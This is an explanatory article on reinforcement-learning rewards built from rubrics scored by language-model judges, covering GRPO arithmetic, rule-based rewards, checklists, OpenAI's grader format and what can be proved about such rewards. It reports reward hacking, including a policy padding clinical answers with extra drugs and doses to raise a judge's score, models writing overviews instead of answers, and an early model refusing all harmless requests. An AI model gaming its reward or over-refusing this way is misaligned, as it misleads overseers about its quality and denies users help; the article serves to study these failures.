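# Reward specifications that call learned classifiers or language-model judges

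## Reward rules whose conditions a model decides

In pre-training, developers train a neural network to continue text from a very large collection. They then train the resulting language model on tasks, much of the time without showing it correct answers. Instead, the model writes its own answers, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. This process is called reinforcement learning, and the model being trained is called the policy.

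An ordinary program can work out the reward for a sum or a piece of code, but not for an answer to a question about a sick child. Developers now often write rewards for such answers as a list of conditions in plain language and have a second neural network decide which conditions each answer meets. Anyone can read the list, but the network that applies it consists of billions of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about which answers it will accept.

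### How a score changes a model

A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the reward function scores each of them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

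Training makes answers above the group's mean more probable and those below it less probable. Every token (word fragment) in an answer has the same advantage, so a sound sentence in a poor answer also becomes less probable. Groups contain 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath*; 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model; and 8 in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training on error-prone rewards.

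Because of the subtraction and division, the advantages depend only on how rewards differ within a group. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged.

The original form of GRPO also includes a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. The penalty's coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and the rubric training in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* had no effective penalty. When the penalty is this weak or absent, the result of training depends heavily on what the reward measures.

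### From code checks to rubrics

The simplest reward is a code check, a condition that an ordinary program decides. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A deterministic function gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. During training with these rewards, average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

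The DeepSeek team did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. No program can test whether an answer is helpful, so for general requests the team trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second training stage, because longer exposure could lead the policy to exploit them.

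So the open-ended tasks need some learned judgment. One option is a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Another is to ask a language model for a single grade from 1 to 10. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that preference models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to rely on length, formatting and the annotators' own biases. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) emphasize that a single grade combines many qualities into one number and doesn't show why an answer failed. A list of separate conditions at least shows where the points came from, and its author can change one condition without changing the others.

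There is also some evidence that lists train better models. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO on medical and science questions. They report relative gains over the single-grade reward of up to 31% on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. But the variant with these gains showed the judge the whole list and asked for one grade, rather than adding up separate decisions. The version with a fixed weighted sum did somewhat worse overall, and the researchers call such sums easier to interpret but potentially brittle. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader on HealthBench, so some of the larger gain may come from learning what that model grades highly. The multiple-choice result is mostly free of this problem.

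A smaller comparison in the same work helps separate the effect of listing criteria from that of providing a reference answer. With single grades, the trained model scored 23.9% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Criteria that a model had written without a reference answer gave 32.0%, and criteria written with one gave 35.9%. A list of criteria therefore seems to help about as much as a reference answer, and the two together help more. Lists also made judges of every size better at picking a physician-approved answer over a deliberately damaged copy, and the smallest judges gained most. This matters because training needs a very large number of judgments, and smaller judges take less compute to run.

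### Verdicts and the rule that combines them

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, written for one prompt or for a whole task, that a program uses to compute a reward. Each criterion states in words one condition that an answer meets or fails. The judge, which papers also call a grader or verifier, is the neural network that decides whether an answer meets a criterion. Its output on one criterion is a verdict, usually 1 for met and 0 for not met. The combining rule is the formula that turns the verdicts into one number.

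A learned predicate is a criterion whose truth a neural network decides, whereas a program decides a code check. One rubric can contain both. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion, weight 1, and a program in place of the judge. Learned predicates and code checks offer different kinds of assurance. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, notes in a footnote that a reader can interpret rubric rewards but no deterministic check can confirm them.

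The usual combining rule is a normalized weighted sum. With weights w₁ to wₖ and verdicts v₁ to vₖ,

reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that prompts with long and short rubrics are comparable.

An invented example is a rubric for a parent's question about a toddler who has been vomiting for a day. Triage, meaning how soon the child needs a doctor, matters most. Suppose the policy writes four answers and, for now, that the judge makes no mistakes.

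| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct triage | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Warning signs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hydration advice | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disclaimer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Answer A meets only the first criterion and scores 5/10. Answer B gets the triage wrong but meets the other three criteria, and also scores 5/10. The group's mean is 0.475 and its standard deviation is about 0.179, so the advantages are +0.14 for A and B, +1.26 for C and −1.54 for D. GRPO therefore makes A and B more probable by the same small amount, although a doctor would be unlikely to call them equally good.

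Many rubrics also list faults, with negative weights, and there are two conventions for scoring them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that credits an answer for each fault it avoids and divides the total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. HealthBench instead subtracts points for each fault, divides the total by the sum of the positive weights only, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

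Suppose the toddler rubric gains a fifth criterion, "recommends an unsafe dose of a drug", with weight −5. A blank answer now earns 5/15, or 0.33, under the formula with credit for avoidance, and 0 under the HealthBench rule. This difference mostly disappears in GRPO, because both rewards are the same signed total of points after a shift and a rescaling, which the advantage formula removes. The two rules produce different advantages only when clipping changes a score. If answer D also contained the unsafe dose, its signed total would be 2 − 5 = −3. The HealthBench rule would clip its score to 0, the same as the blank answer's, while the other formula would give it 0.13, below the blank answer's 0.33.

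The wording of a criterion also has to agree with its sign. Gunjal and colleagues print two sample rubrics, each with one "pitfall" criterion at weight −1. The medical criterion describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. The science criterion describes a virtue, avoiding a certain wrong assumption, so a program that took both literally would subtract a point from a good science answer. For their weighted-sum runs, the researchers gave pitfalls a positive weight of 0.9, on the understanding that the wording is always positive. That would fix the science criterion but reward medical answers that omit the risks. In one of their tests, the HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. They suspect that models are poor at writing such criteria.

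Slips like this can go unnoticed because there are so many verdicts that no person reads them all. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, nearly ten per conversation. A batch in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* holds 120 prompts with 8 answers each. At ten criteria per prompt, one such batch would require 9,600 verdicts.

### Reward hacking

A rubric stands in for something else, such as a good doctor's opinion of the answer in the toddler example. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while what it stands for stalls or gets worse. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target.

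Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in training, and call the pair hackable if some change of policy would raise the average proxy reward and lower the average true reward. In one example, a robot cleans three rooms that the owner values equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the other two cleaned. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the robot's fixed choices of rooms, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen.

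That reassurance no longer holds when the policy acts at random, as a language model does when it samples answers. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. In the toddler example, suppose the doctor thinks correct triage is worth 10 points, not 5, and agrees with the rubric's other weights. The rubric then never strictly reverses the doctor's order for any two single answers, but it can do so for two policies. Suppose one policy gives the correct triage and nothing else half of the time, and a blank answer otherwise, while the other always gives warning signs and hydration advice with the wrong triage. The rubric prefers the second policy, with an average of 0.4 against 0.25, but the doctor prefers the first, with an average of 5 points against 4.

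Practically every rubric is hackable by this standard, so the label barely helps distinguish good rubrics from bad ones. A rubric counts as hackable if a harmful improvement exists anywhere, even if training never finds it, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is conservative. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that a higher reward usually goes with better answers early in training, but later in training, strong optimization typically pushes the policy towards unusual outputs on which the evaluator is unreliable.

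With a rubric, this can go wrong in several places, one of which is the judge. Suppose answer B contains the sentence "see a doctor if you are worried" and the judge wrongly accepts it as correct triage. B's reward rises to 1.0 and the group's mean to 0.6. B's advantage rises from +0.14 to +1.37. A's advantage falls from +0.14 to −0.34, so training now discourages the answer with the right triage, even though the judge assessed A correctly.

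The combining rule can cause harm even when the judge makes no errors, as the tie between A and B showed. Some faults also fall outside the rubric. An answer that meets all four original criteria but adds a false claim about a drug still earns 1.0, because no criterion covers drugs. In their experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues similarly distinguish failures of the judge from limitations of the rubric, and they find that a better judge reduces the judge's failures but does not fix the rubric's limitations.

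Any reward of this kind therefore raises two questions. The first is how much someone can establish before training if they have the rubric and the formula but cannot inspect the judge. The second is how much the model learns to give better answers during training, and how much it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, the easier criteria and whatever the rubric leaves out.

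## How the rules and the judge calls are written

How much anyone can establish about a reward before training depends on which parts of it are readable and which parts a neural network computes. This division varies considerably, even between systems whose specifications look similar. In some, the network evaluates one narrow question at a time and a short formula combines the results. In others, the network also weighs the results, and the rubric's weights are only text in its prompt.

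### Yes/no questions under a fitted formula

In an early example from OpenAI, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot that refused dangerous requests in a set style without refusing harmless ones. After a first training run on labels from human annotators, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, because the labeled data contained too few cases where a refusal ranked low. In another experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. Correcting such data often means labeling it again, so the team put the instructions directly into the reward.

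The lowest layer of this reward is a list of 21 propositions, which are criteria such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A judge receives the conversation, a description of the policy and a few examples, and may reply only yes or no. The reward uses the judge's probabilities for these two words, so each verdict is a number between 0 and 1.

The next layer sorts answers into five classes, from "ideal" down to "disallowed". Each class has a definition in terms of propositions, and a program multiplies the matching probabilities. In a simplified version, for a request that the model should refuse, an ideal answer refuses, is not judgmental and does not comply. A less good answer refuses in a judgmental way, and an unacceptable one complies. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for "refuses", 0.3 for "judgmental" and 0.1 for "complies" (these numbers are invented). Then:

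ideal = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567

less good = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.243

unacceptable = 0.1

These add up to 0.91, because the other 0.09 belongs to answers that neither refuse nor comply. The program rescales the three numbers to add up to 1, which gives 0.62, 0.27 and 0.11. The multiplication treats the three judgments as independent, although an answer that refuses is less likely to comply.

The top layer is a sum:

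total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is the probability of a proposition or a class. For requests that call for a firm refusal there are 20 of them, 15 for propositions and 5 for classes. The team did not choose the weights by hand. It generated four answers of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts, and the written policy determined their correct order. For every pair of answers in which one should rank higher, the fitting procedure then tried to minimize

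max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

This is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. A laptop can fit the weights in a couple of minutes. The team used the same propositions to screen the generated answers, so the fitting data may share some of the judge's mistakes.

The size of the weights matters because the rule's score is added to a reward model's score. With hand-set class weights between −1 and 1, a medium-sized policy refused in the ideal style only 2.9% of the time. Multiplying those weights by ten raised this to 67.5%, and the fitted weights gave 76.7%.

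A person can read the propositions, the class definitions and the weights. The reward also depends on two networks, the judge and a reward model. The reward model has no written criteria, and a high enough score from it could outweigh the rule. It was still somewhat useful, since needless refusals rose slightly when the team dropped it for safety-related prompts.

#### How well the judge answered

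The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to tune the judge's prompts, then used the same answers to compare judges of four sizes. Average accuracy over the propositions rose with size, from 43.8% for the smallest judge to 68.1%, 74.8% and finally 93.6%. The largest judge was about as big as GPT-4. Because the researchers had tuned the prompts on these answers, accuracy on new ones could be lower.

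A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on any particular criterion. As judge size increased, accuracy on whether an answer states that the model can't comply rose from 5.6% to 94.4%, fell to 29.1%, then rose to 98.3%. The largest judge was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language, but only 82.9% of the time about whether an answer fully complied.

A poor judge damaged the total reward less than these figures suggest. The smallest judge did worse than chance on the propositions, but the total reward computed with it ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 5.2% of comparisons for firm refusals. This is probably because a formula can use a probability that is always too high, as long as it is higher for some answers than for others. For harmless requests, however, the error rate was 32.7% with the smallest judge and 1.5% with the largest.

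#### What the rules achieved

Members of the team then labeled the trained models' replies to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. They measured the share of replies without disallowed content and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
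|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-trained model scored better than the model trained on human labels because it made fewer needless refusals, though it produced slightly more disallowed content. Its lead over the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, was not much more than one standard error. The benefit was clearer on a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A separate safety classifier found no violation in 95.2% of the rule-trained model's replies, compared with 85.7% for the helpfulness-only model and 98.8% for the model trained on human labels.

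### One verdict per criterion, or one score for the whole list

In Rule Based Rewards, a formula combines the judge's answers. Gunjal and colleagues compared this arrangement, which they call explicit aggregation, with an implicit one. In the explicit version the judge decides each criterion separately and a program computes the normalized weighted sum. In the implicit version the judge receives the prompt, the answer and the whole list, and returns one score from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1:

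implicit reward = f(prompt, answer, criterion 1, …, criterion k)

Here f is a neural network. Both versions use the same rubric, but only the explicit one has a readable combining rule.

Their rubric on correcting a patient's blood acidity shows the difference. It has seven criteria: two labeled Essential, three Important, one Optional and one Pitfall. For the explicit version, the researchers turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, which add up to 5.3 across the seven criteria. One Essential criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours. A naive calculation gives 780 units, which could harm the patient. Failing this criterion lowers the score by 1.0/5.3, or about 0.19, whatever the other verdicts are. A doctor who thinks 0.19 is too small a penalty for a dose five times too large can raise the weight.

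The implicit version has no such number. "Essential" is a word in the judge's prompt, and its effect could vary from one answer to the next. In one test, removing the labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the labels may have had little effect.

With the implicit version, nobody has to choose weights, and the judge reads each answer only once. These rubrics average 7.5 criteria and the policy writes 16 answers per prompt, so judging each criterion separately would take about 120 judge calls per prompt instead of 16. The implicit version also produced the gains on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond described earlier, so developers who want the strongest model have some reason to choose it even though it is harder to analyze.

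Only the explicit version contains RLVR as a special case, because an implicit rubric with one criterion is still a call to a network.

A language model can also write the readable text of the specification. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, wrote those for about 20,000 science prompts. Both models worked from reference answers. A short generic rubric used for every prompt, with criteria such as "the response is concise", did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required.

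### Checks that a model writes as code

Some conditions, such as whether an answer contains the letter R at least three times, are hard for a language model to judge but easy for a program to check. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses both a language-model judge and a program on the same criterion where possible.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, wrote the checklists. For each of 130,000 user instructions, it read answers of varying quality from smaller models, listed the ways they could fail, and gave each item an importance from 0 to 100. The same model then judged answers. It scored each answer 25 times on every item, from 0 to 100, because single scores vary a lot, and a program averaged the scores. If the model was highly confident that code could check an item exactly, it also wrote a short program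 that gave 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The item's final score was then the average of the program's score and the judge's mean score.

This averaging weakens the exact checks. If a program counts only two Rs and returns 0, but the judge gives 90, the item scores 45, and an answer that certainly fails gets almost half the credit. In other cases the judge's score offsets an error in the code. One answer to an instruction to translate a greeting into Spanish was a jumble of fragments in several languages, which the code scored 100 and the judge scored 0. Anyone can read and rerun a program that a model wrote, but the program may still test something other than the criterion.

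The training method also differs from GRPO. The policy wrote two answers to each instruction, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item. They then trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The pairs are fixed before training starts, so the policy can't keep trying new answers on the judge, which should make the judge's mistakes harder to exploit.

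Some exploitation seems to have happened anyway. In early experiments, the models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, and the researchers suspected reward hacking. They added one item to every checklist, with the maximum importance of 100. It requires the answer to address the request directly, leave out off-topic material and match the context in tone. This item covers several aspects of quality, although the researchers wanted each item to cover only one. Only a judge can decide whether an answer meets it, so adding it made the reward depend more on the judge.

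Training improved a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Using only the judge gave 73.8%, and using only the code gave 73.6%. When the same judge gave one overall score without a checklist, the result was 70.3%, lower than before training. With a version of the model that had no earlier instruction training, however, leaving out the code raised the FollowBench result from 51.7% to 55.3%.

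The paper's title is somewhat too strong. One ordinary reward model lowered the FollowBench figure to 69.5%, but on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, its win rate was 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for checklists. Checklists seem to help most when an instruction has several distinct requirements that an answer can miss.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Scoring the answers took about four days on eight high-end processors. With 5 judge samples instead of 25, scoring took 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

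### A restricted reward language and its escape hatches

Researchers usually write their rewards as ordinary programs, so the border between rule and network can lie anywhere in the code. OpenAI's service for training customers' models had a configuration format that made the border explicit. OpenAI's *Graders* describes four basic types of grader:

- `string_check` compares two strings and returns 0 or 1.
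- `text_similarity` measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text.
- `score_model` sends a prompt to a language model, which returns a number.
- `python` runs a function that the customer has written.

A fifth type, the multigrader, combines the results with a formula. An example from OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. The model has to give a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. In shortened form, the reward is:

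```json
{
  "type": "multi",
  "graders": {
    "compliant": {
      "type": "string_check",
      "operation": "eq",
      "input": "sample.output_json.compliant",
      "reference": "item.compliant"
    },
    "explanation": {
      "type": "score_model",
      "model": "gpt-4o-2024-08-06",
      "input": "grading instructions, policy, examples, answer"
    }
  },
  "calculate_output": "0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation"
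}
```

In a working file, double curly braces surround references to data. The service replaces `sample` fields with parts of the policy's answer and `item` fields with parts of the training example. It does the same inside the grading prompt, so some of the judge's input is text generated by the policy.

The last line is the combining rule. A formula like this can use five operators (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers) and eight functions (`min`, `max`, `abs`, `floor`, `ceil`, `exp`, `sqrt` and `log`). It can't use loops, and one multigrader can't contain another. The formula receives only the numbers that the graders return, not the text of the answer.

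These few parts are enough for most rules that developers want. Multiplying two scores makes one of them a gate, so `compliant * explanation` is 0 when the label is wrong, however good the explanation is. For a score x between 0 and 1, `floor(x + 0.5)` is 1 if x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the language can express a threshold without an "if". Readers can draw some conclusions without knowing anything about GPT-4o. In the example, an answer with the wrong label can't score above 0.5, and one with the right label can't score below it.

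An escape hatch is a construct in a restricted language that lets in computation the language was built to exclude. The formula language would be easy to analyze completely if its inputs came only from string comparisons. The `python` and `score_model` graders bring in almost anything else. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, which documents the same format on the company's Foundry platform, adds another hatch, a grader that calls a remote server. They hide different things:

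| Escape hatch | What a reader of the configuration can see | What stays hidden | Same score on a second run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `python` | The full code | Nothing, although the code may be hard to follow | Yes, unless the code uses something like random numbers |
| `score_model` | The prompt, the model's name and its settings | How the model gets from the prompt to a score | Not reliably |
| Remote endpoint | That the reward depends on a server | Whatever runs on the server | Only if the server's owner ensures it |

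The `python` option is the least opaque. OpenAI limited the code to 256 kB and two minutes of running time, with no network access, so it could not call a language model. Anyone can rerun the code on any answer. But it may contain loops and long chains of conditions, which can make it impractical to work out what it does for every possible answer. It could even include a small trained classifier stored as a list of numbers, and reading the code would then reveal little about how it scores answers.

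A `score_model` grader is a typical learned predicate, except that it returns a graded score instead of a verdict of 0 or 1. The service forces the score into a range that the developer sets, which limits how much harm one bad judgment can do to the total but not how often bad judgments happen. It counts any reply that isn't a number as 0, so a failed judge call and a worthless answer earn the same reward. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists separate error flags and a score for each grader, so a developer who tests a configuration can tell the two apart.

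Readers of a specification cannot tell even what kind of computation a remote endpoint runs. The server could run a string comparison, a language model or a queue of human reviewers, and its owner could replace one with another during training. Microsoft offered this grader only in a private preview and did not publish its interface. Yet Microsoft (2026) groups endpoint graders with string checks and Python code as "deterministic" and recommends all three over model graders. The format does not guarantee that an endpoint is deterministic, so this advice holds only for servers that run fixed, repeatable code.

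A grader with a mechanical-sounding name can also rely on a learned model. One option for `text_similarity` is cosine similarity, which uses an OpenAI neural network to turn two texts into numerical representations and then compares them. OpenAI allowed this option only for evaluating models, not for training them.

OpenAI is retiring the format. According to its *Deprecations* page, fine-tuning closed to new organizations in May 2026, and the remaining active customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The page listed shutdown dates of October 23, 2026 for o4-mini, the only model that OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning supported, and November 30, 2026 for the evaluation platform and its graders. Microsoft was still extending its version in April 2026, when it added three GPT-4.1 models as judges.

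### Arithmetic inside the judge's prompt

Developers who have a formula language sometimes put the combining rule in the judge's prompt instead. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example for customers, does this. The task was to read a patient description and reply with a single phrase, such as a diagnosis or a drug. The example used 100 training cases and 100 test cases.

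The first reward used only code, with 85% of the weight on approximate string similarity and 15% on an exact match, and the policy hardly improved. The second reward used GPT-4.1 as a judge, with a prompt to start at zero and add 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for the same disease family and 0.15 for partly overlapping terms, or subtract 0.10 for an unrelated answer.

This looks like the weighted sum in the toddler example, but GPT-4.1 did the adding and also had to interpret the rule. The four positive items add up to 1.0, so a perfect answer gets full marks only if the judge also counts an exact match as a synonym. Otherwise, the answer gets 0.65.

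In training, scores sometimes jumped by 20 to 30 percentage points although clinical accuracy did not improve. The policy had learned to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and treatment plans. Where the reference answer was "aspirin", for example, it gave a dose and added a second drug. The task prompt asked for exactly one phrase, but the judge's list had no item that deducted points for extra material.

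OpenAI then wrote a longer prompt with stricter instructions, worked examples and some lines of code-like text:

score = 0.9 × clinical similarity + 0.1 × similarity of wording − 0.05 if a critical word is missing

The judge rated clinical similarity on a six-level scale. The measure of wording similarity was edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. GPT-4.1 had to estimate this number, although a short program can compute it exactly.

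One of the worked examples in this prompt contradicts the rule above it. The reference is "acute pancreatitis" and the answer is "pancreatitis". "Acute" is on the list of critical words, so the score should include a 0.05 penalty, giving 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.78 − 0.05 = 0.793. The example omits the penalty and gives 0.843. The similarity of 0.78 is also doubtful, because removing 6 of 18 characters gives 0.67 under the usual definition. A program would have applied the penalty every time, but it is hard to know what a language model does when its instructions and examples disagree.

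After training with the revised prompt, the average score on the test cases rose from about 0.67 to 0.72. The same grader produced both scores, and the older string-based score did not improve much. OpenAI had also checked the grader's decisions with another of its models, o3, and recommends review by medical experts for real use. So the increase is fairly weak evidence that the clinical answers improved.

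Most of this rule could have been kept out of the prompt. A `python` grader could compute the edit distance, another could look for missing critical words, and GPT-4.1 could return only the clinical similarity. A multigrader could then combine the three as `0.9 * clinical + 0.1 * wording - 0.05 * missing`. GPT-4.1 could still misjudge the clinical similarity, but the penalty and weights would always be applied as written. Limits on the total reward could then be calculated that hold whatever GPT-4.1 returns.

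## What can be proved about the reward without trusting the judge

Papers on rubrics often name readability as an advantage. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a rubric as splitting an evaluation into "interpretable, auditable components", and Gunjal and colleagues want rubrics to provide "human-interpretable supervision". The survey also notes that criteria are ordinary sentences whose ambiguity affects training. It helps to separate what is easy to find out about such a reward from what is very hard.

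### Four kinds of analysis

The division in this table is a working one, not standard terminology.

| Kind of analysis | Question | What a developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | What did the author want to reward? | The text of the rubric |
| Verdict-level analysis | What does the combining rule do for every possible set of verdicts? | The formula |
| Tracing a reward | Which criteria paid for this answer? | A log of the verdicts |
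| Text-level analysis | Which answers earn a high reward? | Knowledge of how the judge responds to any text |

People may be able to read a reward without being able to prove anything about it. Anyone could read OpenAI's long grading prompt for clinical answers, but GPT-4.1 did the arithmetic, so nobody could prove anything about the score. The fitted formula in Rule Based Rewards is nearly the opposite. Few people could tell from its 20 fitted weights what the formula rewards, but a program can immediately calculate the limits of its output.

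Tracing works only for answers that the policy has already written, and it follows the reward back only as far as the judge's verdicts. In the toddler example, a log shows that answer B earned 0.2 for warning signs, 0.2 for hydration advice and 0.1 for the disclaimer, but not which words led to those verdicts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of reward hacking with rubrics, the training judge must return one true or false value per criterion without explanation, so there are no reasons to log.

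### The toddler rubric with an unknown judge

For verdict-level analysis, the judge is an unknown function that returns 0 or 1 for each criterion. It may be wrong, biased or random. Write t for the verdict on triage, s for warning signs, h for hydration advice and d for the disclaimer. With the weights 5, 2, 2 and 1, the rule is

reward = 0.5t + 0.2s + 0.2h + 0.1d

There are only 16 possible sets of verdicts, so a program can check them all. Several facts hold whatever the judge does:

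- The reward always lies between 0 and 1.
- Changing any verdict from 0 to 1 raises the reward (the rule is monotonic).
- Each verdict has a fixed price: 0.5 for triage, 0.2 for warning signs, 0.2 for hydration advice and 0.1 for the disclaimer.
- If the triage verdict is 0, the reward is at most 0.5. If it is 1, the reward is at least 0.5.

The last fact means that an answer with credit for triage never scores below an answer without it, although the two can tie, as A and B did. This holds because the triage weight equals the sum of the other weights. Adding a criterion for a polite tone with weight 1 would break this property. An answer with credit for everything except triage would then earn 6/11, or 0.55, while an answer with credit for triage alone would earn 5/11, or 0.45. A simple program would detect this problem even if the author of the new criterion might miss it.

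The weights also limit how much a judge's mistakes can change the reward. If the judge is wrong only about the disclaimer, the reward is off by at most 0.1. This limit doesn't apply to the training signal. Suppose four answers all deserve 0.5 and the judge wrongly gives one of them credit for a disclaimer. The rewards are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer with the wrong reward gets an advantage of +1.73. Answer C, which was correctly scored as the best of its group, got only +1.26. In a group of eight, the same error would produce an advantage of +2.65.

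#### Weights in real rubrics

The same arithmetic applies to rubrics that people use. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines failure score retention as the largest share of the full score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. If triage and warning signs are the core criteria for the toddler question, the value is 0.8, because an answer that omits only the warning signs loses 0.2. The average was 0.95 across 60 rubrics that human experts wrote for professional and command-line tasks. This is partly due to length, since any rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria has a value of 0.95.

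They also compared the order of the weights with the order of importance. Of the 48 rubrics that allowed the comparison, 10 tended to put more weight on less essential criteria. The calculation doesn't require a judge of answers, but it does depend on which criteria are considered essential, and GPT-5.5 decided that by playing five experts in turn. The weights in those 10 rubrics therefore conflict with GPT-5.5's opinion, but human specialists might agree with the rubrics' original authors.

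### What the formula leaves open

Verdict-level analysis covers all 16 sets of verdicts, so it can prove that no answer gets a reward above some limit. For example, if no set with t = 0 gives more than 0.5, then no answer with t = 0 gets more than 0.5. The analysis doesn't show that an answer can reach a given reward, because it includes any sets that no answer could produce. Four 1s give a reward of 1.0, but the judge might not give four 1s to any answer.

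The formula doesn't specify which texts meet a criterion. "Correct triage" might require a particular time limit or only a general recommendation to see a doctor, and the number 0.5 is the same in both cases.

It is also unknown whether one answer can meet two given criteria. Suppose a rubric gives marks for telling the parent to go to hospital now and for explaining how to care for the child at home overnight. The formula treats these criteria as independent variables, but a sensible answer meets at most one of them and so cannot get full marks. The judge might still accept both in an answer that recommends hospital and then describes overnight care at home. Training would then favor this contradictory advice over either clear answer.

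Overlapping criteria cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the toddler rubric lists hydration advice three times in different words, each with weight 2, bringing the total weight to 14. The formula correctly values each of these criteria at 2/14, or 0.14, but this is misleading because one sentence about fluids probably satisfies all three. Hydration advice is then worth 0.43 and triage only 0.36.

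Such overlap does occur when models write the criteria. *ARCO* (2026), which generates new criteria for each step of an agent's work, shows one step with seven identical criteria and another with seven wordings of the same theme.

### Checking criteria against one another

Some checks need no judgment about meaning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts each rubric's criteria into groups, and a program confirms that every criterion appears exactly once, that no group is empty and that all weights are positive. According to the paper, these checks do not verify whether a description is factually correct or covers what it should.

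Checking for overlap or contradiction requires interpreting the sentences, and developers usually use a model for this. In *APTER* (2026), a model looks for criteria that test the same thing or combine several points, then sorts them into groups to keep, modify or delete. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses a majority vote of three models to decide, among other things, whether a criterion measures a single behavior and whether its scoring conditions contradict each other. The contradiction check covers one criterion at a time, so it wouldn't find the conflict between going to hospital and staying at home.

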